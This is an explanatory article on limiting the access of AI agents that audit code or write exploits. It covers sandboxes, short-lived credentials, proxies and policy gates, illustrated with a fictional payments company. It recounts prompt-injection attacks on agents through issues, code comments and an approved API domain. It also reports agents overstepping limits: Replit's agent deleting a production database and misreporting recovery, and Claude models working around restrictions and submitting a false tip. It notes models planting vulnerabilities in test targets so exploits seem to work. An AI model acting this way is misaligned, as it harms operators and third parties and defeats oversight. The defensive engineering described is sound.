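# Least-Privilege Permissions and Isolated Sandboxes for AI Agents That Audit Code or Write Exploits

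## Code-auditing agents, exploit agents and least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command shell or an API client (a program that calls another system's services). Security teams use agents for two jobs that used to require a specialist. An audit agent analyses code or configuration for security flaws and reports them. An exploit agent writes and runs code to show that an attacker could use a flaw.

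Code-auditing agents and exploit agents both need access to source code, machines to run programs on, and sometimes a network. Limiting access is an old problem in computer security, and many of the solutions are old too. Agents add new difficulties because their next actions are hard to predict and they take in text from strangers as they work. An exploit agent's job is also to make software do what its owners did not intend, and the barriers around the agent are software that it might be able to exploit.

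### How an audit agent works

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop in which a user states a task in ordinary language and the model completes it by calling tools repeatedly. The model only produces text. The harness, which is the software and system prompt that connect a model to its tools, finds the requested call in that text, runs it and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

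Most of an agent's tool calls during an audit read or search code. Suppose the task is to find places where a web service mishandles untrusted input. The agent lists the files, searches for the functions that receive outside input, reads them, and follows the data from one function to the next. It then forms a hypothesis, for instance that one function uses a length value without checking it, even though the sender can set it to anything. Next it looks for reasons the hypothesis might be wrong, such as a check in an earlier function. If it finds none, it writes a report with the file, the line, its reasoning and an estimate of the flaw's severity.

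Static scanners, an older kind of tool, mostly match code against fixed patterns. OpenAI compares its audit agent, Codex Security, to a security researcher who studies a codebase and maps possible attack paths, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI says Codex Security found 11,000 high-impact bugs in a month* (2026). In its first 30 days, the tool scanned more than 1.2 million commits (recorded changes to code) and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity flaws, according to daily.dev's summary. Fourteen of its findings received entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Many real flaws never get an entry, so this count doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, but someone still has to review the more than 11,000 reports.

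The maintainers who sort these reports are often volunteers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the June announcement of a programme to audit open-source software, acknowledges that maintainers already face more reports without more time or resources, so the programme has security engineers review findings before passing them on.

### Why defenders write exploits

An audit agent's report can be fluent and detailed but wrong, and a maintainer may need hours to find out. The maintainer can check the report faster by running a proof of concept, a small exploit written to show that a flaw is real. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI laid out a sequence of defensive work in which validation comes right after discovery, before anyone judges severity or prepares a patch. Codex Security validates findings in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can read,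 change or contact.

The flaws that the PHP project patched in October 2026 show that a bug can go unfixed for years when nobody has a proof of concept. PHP is a programming language that runs roughly 70% of websites. In 2020 a user reported that certain long inputs could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. An outside audit found the same problem in 2024, but still nobody fixed it. *php2shell*, by Calif, the security firm that eventually built the exploit, says this was because "exploitation was not proven". Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, makes the stronger claim that the bugs "couldn't be exploited", although people knew only that nobody had exploited them.

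The PHP Foundation's explanation, quoted at length in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026), is more complicated and more believable. The maintainers feared that a fix would break existing software or force changes on many third-party extensions. They decided by consensus, and the few developers who knew the engine well enough had other work. The foundation also cites "the lack of a known path to remote code execution", meaning a way for a stranger to run commands on the server. Lack of proof was therefore one of several obstacles, but it is the one that an exploit agent can remove.

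Calif started auditing PHP at the end of July 2026 and had a serious finding within days. It had expected little, because others had already run AI-assisted audits over the same code. But its researchers remembered a 2004 vulnerability in PHP's handling of its memory limit and based their questions on it. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with no special tooling, and that the firm thought its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later. On October 21, PHP shipped fixes for two vulnerabilities, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

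Turning the bug into a working exploit was the hard part. Wiz's *PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026) reports that this required chaining several flaws and adapting to each target's memory layout through repeated testing and debugging. With frontier models, the researchers could produce working exploits for several applications in hours. An exploit agent therefore needs an environment where it can fail many times without hurting anyone.

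It also needs a test target that the model has not altered. On the day of the patch, Taylor (2026) complained in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* that the many public proofs of concept did not work against an ordinary PHP server. Some had appeared to work only because the model had added a severe vulnerability to the test server. Taylor also wrongly concluded that no working exploit existed, when Wiz had already demonstrated attacks on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla. The complaint about public proofs of concept holds up better. Six days later, a follow-up from Wiz by Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues (2026), *PHP2Shell*, had still found none that worked from start to finish against an arbitrary target.

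A successful run is good evidence only if the agent could not tamper with the target, and a failed run is weak evidence either way.

Operators have to protect an exploit agent's output as well as restrict its behaviour, because a working proof of concept is a dangerous file. The companies involved tried to keep the PHP flaws quiet until the patches were ready, because current models can quickly turn news of a flaw into an exploit. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that this process broke down at the critical moment. Amazon recorded an exploitation attempt four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

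### Least privilege and three related principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out design principles that security engineers still use. Under one of them, least privilege, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A program whose job is to read code should only be able to read code. This limits the damage when something goes wrong, because a program can only misuse the access it has.

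Three more principles from the same list matter for agents.

- **Fail-safe defaults**: base access on permission rather than exclusion. The operator lists what the agent may do, and the system refuses everything else. A list of forbidden commands works the other way round and fails at the first harmful command that nobody thought of. Finding such commands is close to an exploit agent's job description.
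- **Complete mediation**: check every access to every object. For agents, a policy gate can do the checking. This is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call. If the gate inspects shell commands but some other tool goes around it, the agent has an unguarded way out.
- **Economy of mechanism**: keep the design as simple and small as possible. A person can read a short gate and test it. Nobody can do that with a second language model acting as the gate.

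Christodorescu and colleagues explain why the gate belongs outside the model. Training can make a model very likely to refuse a forbidden action, but the guarantee is only statistical. A monitor that blocks 99% of unauthorized requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can automate the search for those requests.

Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". This is a concern for anyone who runs agents, because a policy gate depends on both.

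Agents also make least privilege harder to apply. A phone app's developer knows what the app does and can list its permissions in advance, but an agent's permissions depend on a task that the user describes in a sentence. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the tracker. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs write access. Starting over with a new policy is secure but discards what the agent has learned so far, and how to change the policy safely partway through is an open research problem. Audits and exploit tests are easier to handle than most tasks because they are narrow and repetitive, so a person can write the policy once, before the agent starts.

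### Permission and authority

Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as "a particular form of allowed access", such as permission to read or permission to write. For an agent, a permission is an action it may take directly. The agent's authority is everything it can cause to happen, directly or through other systems, and can extend far beyond its permissions.

An agent may have permission to edit only one file, a build script. The build system runs that script and probably holds credentials, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder act on a system. It may be able to sign releases or install new versions in production, the live systems and data that serve real users. Whoever controls the script can make the build system do any of this, so the agent has authority over whatever the build system can reach, even though it only has permission to edit one file.

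An agent's authority determines its blast radius, which is the most damage that can follow if the agent errs or somebody takes it over. A review that only lists the agent's permissions will miss most of that potential damage.

### Confused deputies and prompt injection

Norm Hardy's 1988 note *The Confused Deputy* named one way that users can exercise authority they were never given. It describes a compiler on a shared computer that had the right to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The operator's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, so the access check passed. The compiler was a deputy acting for two parties, with no way to distinguish whose authority it was using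 for which purpose.

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Audit agents are vulnerable to it because their job is to read what other people wrote, including comments, documentation, test data and commit messages. An outside contributor to a project can put an instruction in any of these, and an agent that obeys it acts for the contributor with the access its operator gave it. Telling the model to ignore every instruction it finds doesn't solve the problem. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents often have to take direction from what they read, for example when they learn to use a tool from its documentation. They would separate harmful cases from useful ones by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but they note that agents have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

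### A payments company with two agents

The running example is a fictional payments company. It has a source code repository, a test copy of its payment service filled with invented customers, and a production database that holds the real ones. Shops upload files listing the refunds they want to make. The company's audit agent reads the code that handles these files and flags a possible bug. A malformed file might corrupt the server's memory, perhaps badly enough to let the sender run code there. The company then assigns an exploit agent to test this.

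| | Audit agent | Exploit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A snapshot of the repository; documentation for the libraries in use | The audit report; the source of the suspect component; logs and crash output from the test copy |
| Write | One report | A scratch directory; one result file with the proof of concept |
| Run | Search and code-reading tools, none of which execute the company's code | A compiler, a debugger and the proof of concept, all inside a sandbox |
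| Contact | Nothing beyond the harness | The harness and the test copy |

The table includes neither the production database nor any credential for it. The test copy runs the same code, so if the flaw is real, the test copy has it too.

The exploit agent has more authority than its column shows. If the suspicion is right, a successful proof of concept takes over the test server, and the agent can then do whatever that server can do. If a developer once connected the test server to the production database for convenience, the agent could also affect production, which it has no permission to touch.

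Developing an exploit takes debugging, as Wiz's experience with PHP showed, so the exploit agent needs a test copy that it can take apart. Taylor's broken proofs of concept show why the last run should instead use a fresh copy, one to which the agent can send files but whose code and settings it cannot change.

Small additions to the table can give an agent much more access. Suppose the exploit agent asks to download a missing library. The request creates egress, which is network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The company might instead offer a package mirror, an internal store of approved libraries. But many sandboxes share the mirror, and a fault in it could give the agent a path to all of them. Installing the library before the run removes the need for a download.

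Even the audit agent's single report can carry an attack. The exploit agent acts on the report, so a sentence planted in the repository could steer the audit agent, get into the report, and reach an agent that runs code. The company can reduce this risk by making the report a form with fields for the file, the line and the suspected fault. Some risk remains because the exploit agent also needs the audit agent's reasoning, which is free text.

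## Why an audit agent should not hold production credentials

Production credentials are convenient because they let an audit agent immediately check whether a suspicious function runs on the live system, or whether any real record would trigger the bug. Agents also get these credentials by accident, when a developer starts them in a shell that already has the credentials loaded. The argument against giving audit agents production credentials has five premises.

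1. An audit agent reads text that strangers wrote.
2. The model cannot reliably tell this text from its operator's instructions. Attackers often need no deep technical skill to take advantage of this, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out.
3. An agent can also do damage without an attacker, by making a mistake or going further than its task.
4. In either case, whatever access the agent holds can cause harm. A database accepts any permitted query that comes with a valid token, whatever the query is for.
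5. Finding flaws in code rarely takes production access. Calif found the PHP flaws by auditing PHP's source code, not anyone's live website.

A production credential therefore adds a serious risk in return for a small gain. The risk in one run may be low, but companies run audits often. As an invented example, suppose one run in 1,000 misuses the agent's access, and the payments company audits each of the 2,000 code changes it makes in a year. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one misuse is $1 - 0.999^{2000}$, or about 86%. An attacker who keeps trying would raise that chance. Better training can lower the misuse rate, but the company would need many thousands of realistic tests to measure it, which is much harder than checking which credentials the agent holds.

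### Instructions planted in a build pipeline

Many companies run agents inside a build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages code whenever someone proposes a change. These pipelines often hold credentials for publishing software, and on an open-source project anyone can write the text they process.

In December 2025 the security company Aikido published *PromptPwnd*, a study of pipelines that insert outsiders' text into an agent's prompt. One pipeline, in the public repository of Google's command-line coding agent Gemini CLI, used an agent to sort new issues, the bug reports and requests that any user may file. The agent could run some commands, and its environment contained credentials for the repository and for Google's cloud. Aikido showed that an instruction planted in an issue could expose those credentials. Google fixed the problem within four days of the report.

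Sorting issues takes much less access than this. The agent only has to read one issue and return one label from a fixed list. A small program outside the model can check that the label is on the list and attach it, using a credential the agent never receives. A planted instruction could then at most produce a wrong label.

The same arrangement works when an agent audits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a repository. The agent returns its findings, and another program posts them as a comment. Because the comment is free text, an attacker might still use it to publish something the agent has read, such as the source code of a private repository. The attacker could not use it to publish a production password if the agent never had one.

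Christodorescu and colleagues sorted 11 real attacks on agents by the security principles they violated. Four violated least privilege, and all four also let data out to places it should not have gone.

### Mistakes and overreach

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). A code freeze was in force, meaning nobody should have changed the production system, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. But the agent's access to the database still worked, so evidently nothing enforced the freeze.

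Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible". Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases. If the agent had had access to just a development database, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data. The company also started work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss the code with the agent without risk to the code. An audit agent could always work in such a mode, because its job never includes changing anything.

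Lemkin got the data back, even though the agent had reported that a rollback would not work. An agent's account of what damage it caused and why is weak evidence, so investigators need logs that the agent cannot write to. Coverage repeated the agent's statement that it had panicked, but the model generated that text when someone questioned it afterwards.

Replit's agent misused access that it already had. Agents also work around limits on their access, as in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. The report groups the behaviour of the company's Claude models into four categories:

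- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using URL shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages.

Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that the affected systems included a university's server and a state agency's database. In the best-documented case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was tasked with inventing example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded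 it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The police tip fits this description less well, because the model's instructions were to act on pages that nobody had checked. Much of the fault therefore lies with whoever combined that task with a live connection.

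None of these cases involved an audit agent with a production credential. The agents had internet access and tools that could send data as well as fetch it. A tool that could not submit forms would have prevented the police tip. An audit agent that reads a snapshot of a repository needs no internet access, and without it the agent could not have reached any of these sites. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring tools work reliably.

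The report is good evidence that this kind of overreach happens, but it does not show how often. As Rijo points out, Anthropic investigated its own models and gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considers these cases much less severe than the ones in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where Claude models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

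Even if a company gives its audit agent no credentials, the agent may find some in the source code, and an agent that works around restrictions may use them. Developers often leave passwords and keys in test files, configuration files and old versions of the code, and even those that are years old may still work in production. The payments company should therefore search the snapshot for secrets before the agent reads it, remove any it finds and revoke them.

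### Secrets stolen from the auditing service

An auditing service can also lose its credentials when the model makes no mistake. The service CodeRabbit uses AI to review and comment on pull requests. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security took control of one of CodeRabbit's production servers in January 2025.

CodeRabbit ran dozens of conventional code-analysis tools alongside its model. One of them, RuboCop, could execute code from the repository it was checking, and it ran outside CodeRabbit's sandbox. It had also inherited the server's environment variables, which included keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, the database login, and the private key for CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

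The app's private key was the most dangerous of these. Anyone who had it could act as CodeRabbit in every GitHub repository where a customer had installed the app, including private ones. They could read the code, change it, or replace the files that users download. Amiet puts the number of exposed repositories at 1 million, but that figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes repositories on other platforms, which the key could not access. The app had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub. Its GitHub access tokens were short-lived, but this gave little protection because anyone with the key could create new ones.

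CodeRabbit's model reviewed the researchers' malicious pull request and posted a comment warning of a critical security risk. Meanwhile, the server ran the code, because the decision to run RuboCop did not depend on the model's assessment.

Narrower access would have helped in several places. RuboCop needed the submitted files but none of the secrets. Amiet recommends assuming that such tools will run hostile code, isolating them, passing them no environment variables and blocking outgoing traffic where possible. A review requires permission to read code and write comments, but the GitHub app could also change the code. CodeRabbit may have needed this permission for other features, which it could have put in a separate app with a separate key. The app did not have permission to edit the files that define GitHub's automated builds, so an attacker with the stolen key could not change them directly.

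According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company disabled RuboCop within an hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It already used sandboxes as standard, and a later check found that RuboCop was the only service outside them. Automated checks now stop any service from deploying outside a sandbox. The company says in the post's subtitle that nobody accessed customer data, but in the text it says only that the investigation found no evidence of such access.

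The case also matters for companies that buy an auditing service instead of running their own. Suppose the payments company installs one in a repository whose build pipeline automatically releases new code to production. If the service can write to that repository without human approval, the vendor's key is in effect a production credential. The payments company cannot control how the vendor stores the key, but it can limit the damage by refusing write access to code.

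### The blast radius at the payments company

Suppose the payments company's production database holds the records of 200,000 customers, and the audit agent is checking the code for refund files. The table shows the worst outcome at three levels of access if an attacker has taken over the agent through text planted in the code.

| Access | If the agent cannot send data out | If the agent can also send messages out | What the company can repair |
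|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator token | Deletes or alters all 200,000 records, issues false refunds, creates new accounts and switches off logging. It may also be able to make production systems send data out | The same damage, plus a copy of every record for the attacker | Records, if the attacker could not reach the backups. Money already paid out may be gone |
| Read-only production token | Slows the live service with heavy queries, or puts customer data into its report | All 200,000 records leak, along with any keys stored in the database | The company can replace the keys but cannot take back the records |
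| No production access | Misses a flaw or writes a misleading report | The source code leaks, along with any flaw the agent has found | The company can fix the flaw quickly and audit the code again |

Replacing an administrator token with a read-only token removes the risk of deletion but does little to reduce the risk of a leak. For a payments company, a leak may be worse, because a deleted database can sometimes be recovered, as Lemkin's was, while 200,000 leaked customer records can't be made secret again. A read-only token may also let an agent act on another system if the database contains a key for that system.

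Preventing an agent from sending data out is also harder than it looks. By default, Claude's sandbox for running code allowed connections only to a short list of approved addresses, mostly for downloading software packages. The security researcher Johann Rehberger noted in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that the list included Anthropic's own API, where an attacker could also have an account. Approving the API's address did not restrict which account received the data. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how this put users' private data at risk.

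An agent can also leak data through its ordinary output. If the payments company's audit agent posts its findings where outsiders can read them, it can publish a customer's details without a network connection of its own. The company should therefore avoid giving an agent that reads untrusted text both read access to customer data and any channel to outsiders.

### Permissions that combine across agents

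The two halves of that pair can also belong to different agents. Imagine that the payments company runs three agents that share an issue tracker:

- The audit agent reads code and writes its findings in the tracker.
- A support agent reads the tracker to learn about known bugs. It also reads customer records so that it can answer questions from shops, and it leaves notes in the tracker.
- A status agent reads the tracker and publishes updates on a public page.

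An audit agent, a support agent and a status agent could together leak customer records even if each one's permissions suit its job and none can both read those records and publish text. An instruction planted in the code could reach the support agent through the audit agent's findings. The support agent might then copy customer records into a note, and the status agent might publish it. Someone reviewing one agent at a time would miss this risk.

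Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for such chains before anyone runs the agents. The method arranges a company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, departments below it, and individual systems at the bottom. It then gives each pair of separate resources a score, which Parisel calls the compositional blast radius:

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

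D is the tree depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources. It is 0 if only the company contains them both, 1 if they share a department, and so on. F is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. The score is high when two resources are far apart in the organization and at least one is sensitive.

The method next draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, and if at least one pairing of something the first can write with something the second can read scores at or above a threshold. It then counts the actions of every agent that the arrows lead to as part of the first agent's "effective autonomy". This measures exposure but doesn't prove that one agent could control another. If two agents can message each other directly, the method assumes that influence can run both ways, because a reply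 can also carry a planted instruction.

At the payments company, suppose the tracker belongs to engineering and the customer records belong to operations. Only the company as a whole contains both, so D is 0. Customer records get the maximum multiplier of 2, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the highest possible. That is above a threshold of 0.5, so an arrow runs from the audit agent to the support agent, showing a reviewer that planted text might reach an agent with access to customer records.

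The result depends heavily on how the company draws the tree. If the tracker and the customer records both belong to a payments department, D is 1 and the score falls to 2 × ⅛ = 0.25, so the arrow disappears even though the danger is the same. The method also draws no arrow from the support agent to the status agent if they share only the tracker, because the distance from a resource to itself is zero. Parisel intentionally leaves such direct contact to ordinary access controls, even though this is the step at which the customer records would become public. The method is useful for finding agents that deserve a closer look, but a low score does not show that a combination is safe.

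The company can break the chain at any link. The simplest change is probably to let the status agent publish only text that a person has approved.

### Flaws that appear only in production

The fifth premise, that finding flaws in code rarely takes production access, is the easiest to attack. Some flaws are not in the code. The payments company's test server might be connected to its production database without the repository mentioning it, so an audit agent that reads only the repository could miss this dangerous connection. It would also miss a storage folder left open to the public, or an emergency permission that nobody removed. Tests on invented data can miss flaws in the code too. A refund record from 2016 might have a format that crashes today's code, while the invented customers in the test copy all have modern records.

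Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access so that it performs better and restricting its access to what the task requires. Keeping an audit agent away from production limits what it can find, and a company that ignores this will miss real flaws.

However, the agent needs information from production, and it can get much of this without a credential. For example, a script that the operations team controls can export a configuration snapshot with the firewall rules, each account's permissions and the list of network connections. The script removes the secrets and places the file next to the code. The snapshot would reveal the connection between the test server and the production database, but it would miss anything that changed after the export or that the script's author forgot to include. Removing the secrets also hides flaws in them, such as one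 password that opens both the test system and production. The script can reveal reuse by replacing each secret with a random label, using the same label for identical secrets. The snapshot still describes the company's defences, so the agent that reads it should have no way to send it out.

For flaws that depend on data, the company can make a masked copy of the database, with names, card numbers and other personal details replaced. A masked copy preserves the volume of the real data and some of its oddities, but masking can remove the oddity that causes the bug. If an unusually long name crashes the refund code, replacing it with "Jane Smith" makes the crash disappear. Masking that keeps the length and character types of each value helps, but it also keeps more information about real people. Even without names, someone who knows the date and amount of a few payments may be able to recognize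 a customer.

A third option is a separate service that holds the production credential and answers a fixed set of questions. For example, the agent could request the number of refund records over a certain length, and the service would return it. This uses current data and reveals very little per answer. However, somebody has to think of the questions in advance, and a large part of an audit's purpose is to find flaws that nobody thought of. If the company lets the agent write its own database queries instead, the agent has read access again, through the service.

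Even a fixed set of questions can leak data if the agent is allowed to ask enough of them. Eighteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one customer among 200,000, because their answers can distinguish 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possibilities. The service can refuse to answer questions about small groups, but the difference between two permitted totals can still expose one person. It therefore also needs to limit the number of questions and record what the agent asks.

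When none of these options is enough, the agent can write down the check it wants, and an engineer with production access can decide whether to run it. This is slow, and it works only if the engineer understands the check well enough to notice if it is harmful. Most audits should rarely need this.

The case for giving an audit agent production credentials is strongest when it audits only live configuration, for example by looking for mistakes in a company's cloud accounts as they appear, because a snapshot may be too old. A read-only credential that covers settings but excludes customer data and stored secrets can then be reasonable, preferably one that expires soon after the run. Such an agent should not also read code from outside contributors. Even then, it will read some text that strangers can influence, because log entries and the names of uploaded files often come from users.

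## Short-lived credentials and checks on each tool call

Even an audit agent that only reads a snapshot depends on credentials, because a program has to fetch the snapshot from the repository and deliver the finished report. An audit of live settings also needs credentials to read those settings. The payments company can limit the danger by issuing narrow credentials that expire quickly and by checking every tool call before it runs. It needs both because a narrow token limits whoever holds it, including a thief outside the company, while a check on each call can use information that the token doesn't carry, such as the exact arguments and what the agent has already read.

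### One credential from request to expiry

A developer proposes a change to the refund code, which starts audit job 4817. The company's job system gives the job a signed statement of its identity that other jobs cannot forge. Before the model starts, a setup program uses this statement to request access to the repository from a broker, a service that issues credentials.

The broker looks up job 4817 in a record that the agent cannot edit. It confirms that the job is open and is an audit, then reads the permissions allowed for audits from a fixed list. It issues a token that names one repository, allows only reading, expires after 15 minutes and carries the job's number, so that the logs show which job used it. The setup program downloads the snapshot, removes any secrets it finds and tells the broker to revoke the token. The model starts only after these steps. When the audit ends, a delivery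 program gets a new token that lets it add one report to the security team's queue, and the agent never holds either token.

Many tokens are self-contained, so a service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the broker. Such a service may keep accepting a revoked token until the 15 minutes are up, unless it also checks whether the job is still open.

*AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a system that gives each task a stable identity and uses a lease to record which runner (the process doing the work) currently owns it. Before forwarding a tool call, the system checks the caller, the tool, the task's scope and the lease. If a runner freezes and later resumes after a replacement has taken over its task, its calls fail because it has lost the lease, even if its token is still valid.

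Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares a broad bearer token with three stricter arrangements: a token that lists the permitted actions and resources, a token that is also tied to a cryptographic key, and a check by an external policy engine. The holder of a key-bound token signs each request's address and method with a private key, so someone who steals the token but not the key cannot use it. The key-bound version passed all eight tests planned for it, which included a stolen token, a mismatched key and a replayed signature. The tests cover only cases the developers anticipated. Key binding does not protect against an attacker who controls the program that signs the requests.

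### A proxy that keeps the secret

When an agent has to call a service during a run, the company can still keep the credential away from it by placing a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential. The proxy identifies the job that sent the request, using information the agent cannot change, and checks whether that job is allowed to make it. If so, the proxy adds the credential, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can misuse the service during the run, within the limits the proxy enforces, but cannot copy the credential and use it elsewhere later.

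Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a simplified proxy of this type in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. They work at Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version of the system. The person responsible for a data source sets the maximum permissions any agent can have for it, and an agent's developer can only narrow them. The proxy also edits the results that come back, for example by dropping records or masking fields.

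The experiment tested four models in simulated versions of the office systems Jira and ServiceNow. A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or the agent completed a forbidden change. Across 3,621 trials, the failure rate was 57.6% for agents with only a prompt and 0.2% for agents behind the proxy. The share of requests fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%, but some of the lost work broke the rules, and useful work that stayed within the rules rose by about 22 percentage points.

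The proxy did not stop every leak. In four final answers, the agent had worked out an exact protected value that the proxy had withheld, and in another trial it learned something from the number of rows left after filtering. The payments company's fixed-question service has the same weakness.

### How much a short lifetime helps

A simple measure of exposure is the number of minutes during which a stolen token would work. Compare one token that lasts 90 days with forty tokens, one for each of forty jobs, that last 15 minutes each:

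$$90 \times 24 \times 60 = 129{,}600 \text{ minutes} \qquad 40 \times 15 = 600 \text{ minutes}$$

The short-lived tokens are usable for 1/216 as long as the long-lived token. The payments company runs more audits than this, 2,000 a year or about 493 every 90 days. One 15-minute token for each of those 493 audits adds up to 7,395 minutes, which is still only about 6% of the long-lived token's total.

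The calculation doesn't measure how likely a theft is or how much damage a thief could do in the time available. A program can easily copy a repository in fifteen minutes, so short lifetimes do little against an attacker who controls the agent during the run. They help most against someone who finds a token later, in a log, a backup or an old version of the code.

Renewal can also defeat the purpose of short-lived credentials. A six-hour job needs 24 consecutive 15-minute tokens. If the agent can renew its token without limit, it can keep its access indefinitely. The broker should stop renewing the token when the job closes or reaches a maximum length.

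### Where short-lived credentials fail

Sharing a token between jobs undoes most of these benefits. The token needs the combined permissions of every job that uses it, the logs no longer show which job did what, and the company cannot revoke it for one job without stopping the others. A shared credential contributed to OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

Logs can also expose credentials. A harness that records full requests also records any tokens in them, and more people can usually read a company's logs than its secret store. An exploit agent also has to read crash output, which can contain a copy of the crashed program's memory, including any credentials the program was using. The test copy of the program should therefore hold only credentials that work nowhere else.

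The broker's own credential can create new tokens, just as CodeRabbit's private key could. Switching to short-lived tokens therefore moves a company's most dangerous secret into the broker, so no agent or code-analysis tool should run on the broker's machine.

A broker can also be persuaded to grant too much access, particularly if a language model decides what each job needs. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025) builds on task-based access control (TBAC), in which a task's permissions are pairs of a tool and a transaction type. For the refund audit, the pairs would be *(repository, read)* and *(report queue, create)*. It is sensible that the permissions start and end with the task, but using a model as the judge is riskier because an agent that has read a planted instruction can pass on a convincing reason for wider access.

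A fixed list avoids this. Someone at the payments company lists the maximum permissions for each type of job, and the broker looks them up. A model could still propose fewer permissions than the maximum, since a bad proposal would only stop the job from working.

Narrow tokens also have drawbacks. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) lists the extra infrastructure needed to manage them and the problems they cause when a legitimate task turns out to need more access than they grant.

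### One tool call through a policy gate

Even a well-scoped token usually permits more than the task requires. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to transfer $100 to Bob. OAuth, the standard way for websites to give other programs limited access, lets the user grant permission to make transfers, but the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient. Finer permissions such as "transfer up to $500" don't solve this, because an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499.

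A policy gate can do better because it sees the whole call. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* advises companies to check every call against a written policy before it runs, and to pass along the identities of both the agent and the user. A gate has four things to check:

- the tool;
- its arguments;
- the data involved;
- the destination.

The gate then allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a person. A short policy for the payments company's audit agent could look like this:

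| Tool | What the gate accepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file` | A path that leads to a file in snapshot 4817 or the library documentation | Allow |
| `search_code` | A search term, and a folder inside the snapshot | Allow |
| `read_settings` | The exported settings of the payment service, without secrets | Ask the security engineer on duty |
| `write_report` | One call per job, with the file, line, fault, severity and reasoning filled in; destination is the security team's queue | Allow |
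| Anything else | | Refuse |

While following the refund data, the model proposes `read_file` with the path `snapshot-4817/refunds/parser.c`, and the harness passes the call to the gate. The tool is on the list, and the gate resolves the path, including any links, to confirm that the file is inside the snapshot. The setup program has already removed secrets from the data, and the result goes only to the harness. The gate allows the call, the harness runs it, and the log records both steps.

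An outside contributor has left a comment in a test file that comes with the parser, claiming that auditors must send a copy of their findings to a verification address on the web. The model follows the comment and proposes a `write_report` call with that address as its destination. The tool is on the list and every field is filled in, but the gate rejects the call because the destination is wrong. It returns a short error and leaves the job running, so the model can still send its report to the right place. The gate doesn't have to detect that the comment is an attack, and it would reject the same call if the model had made up the address by mistake.

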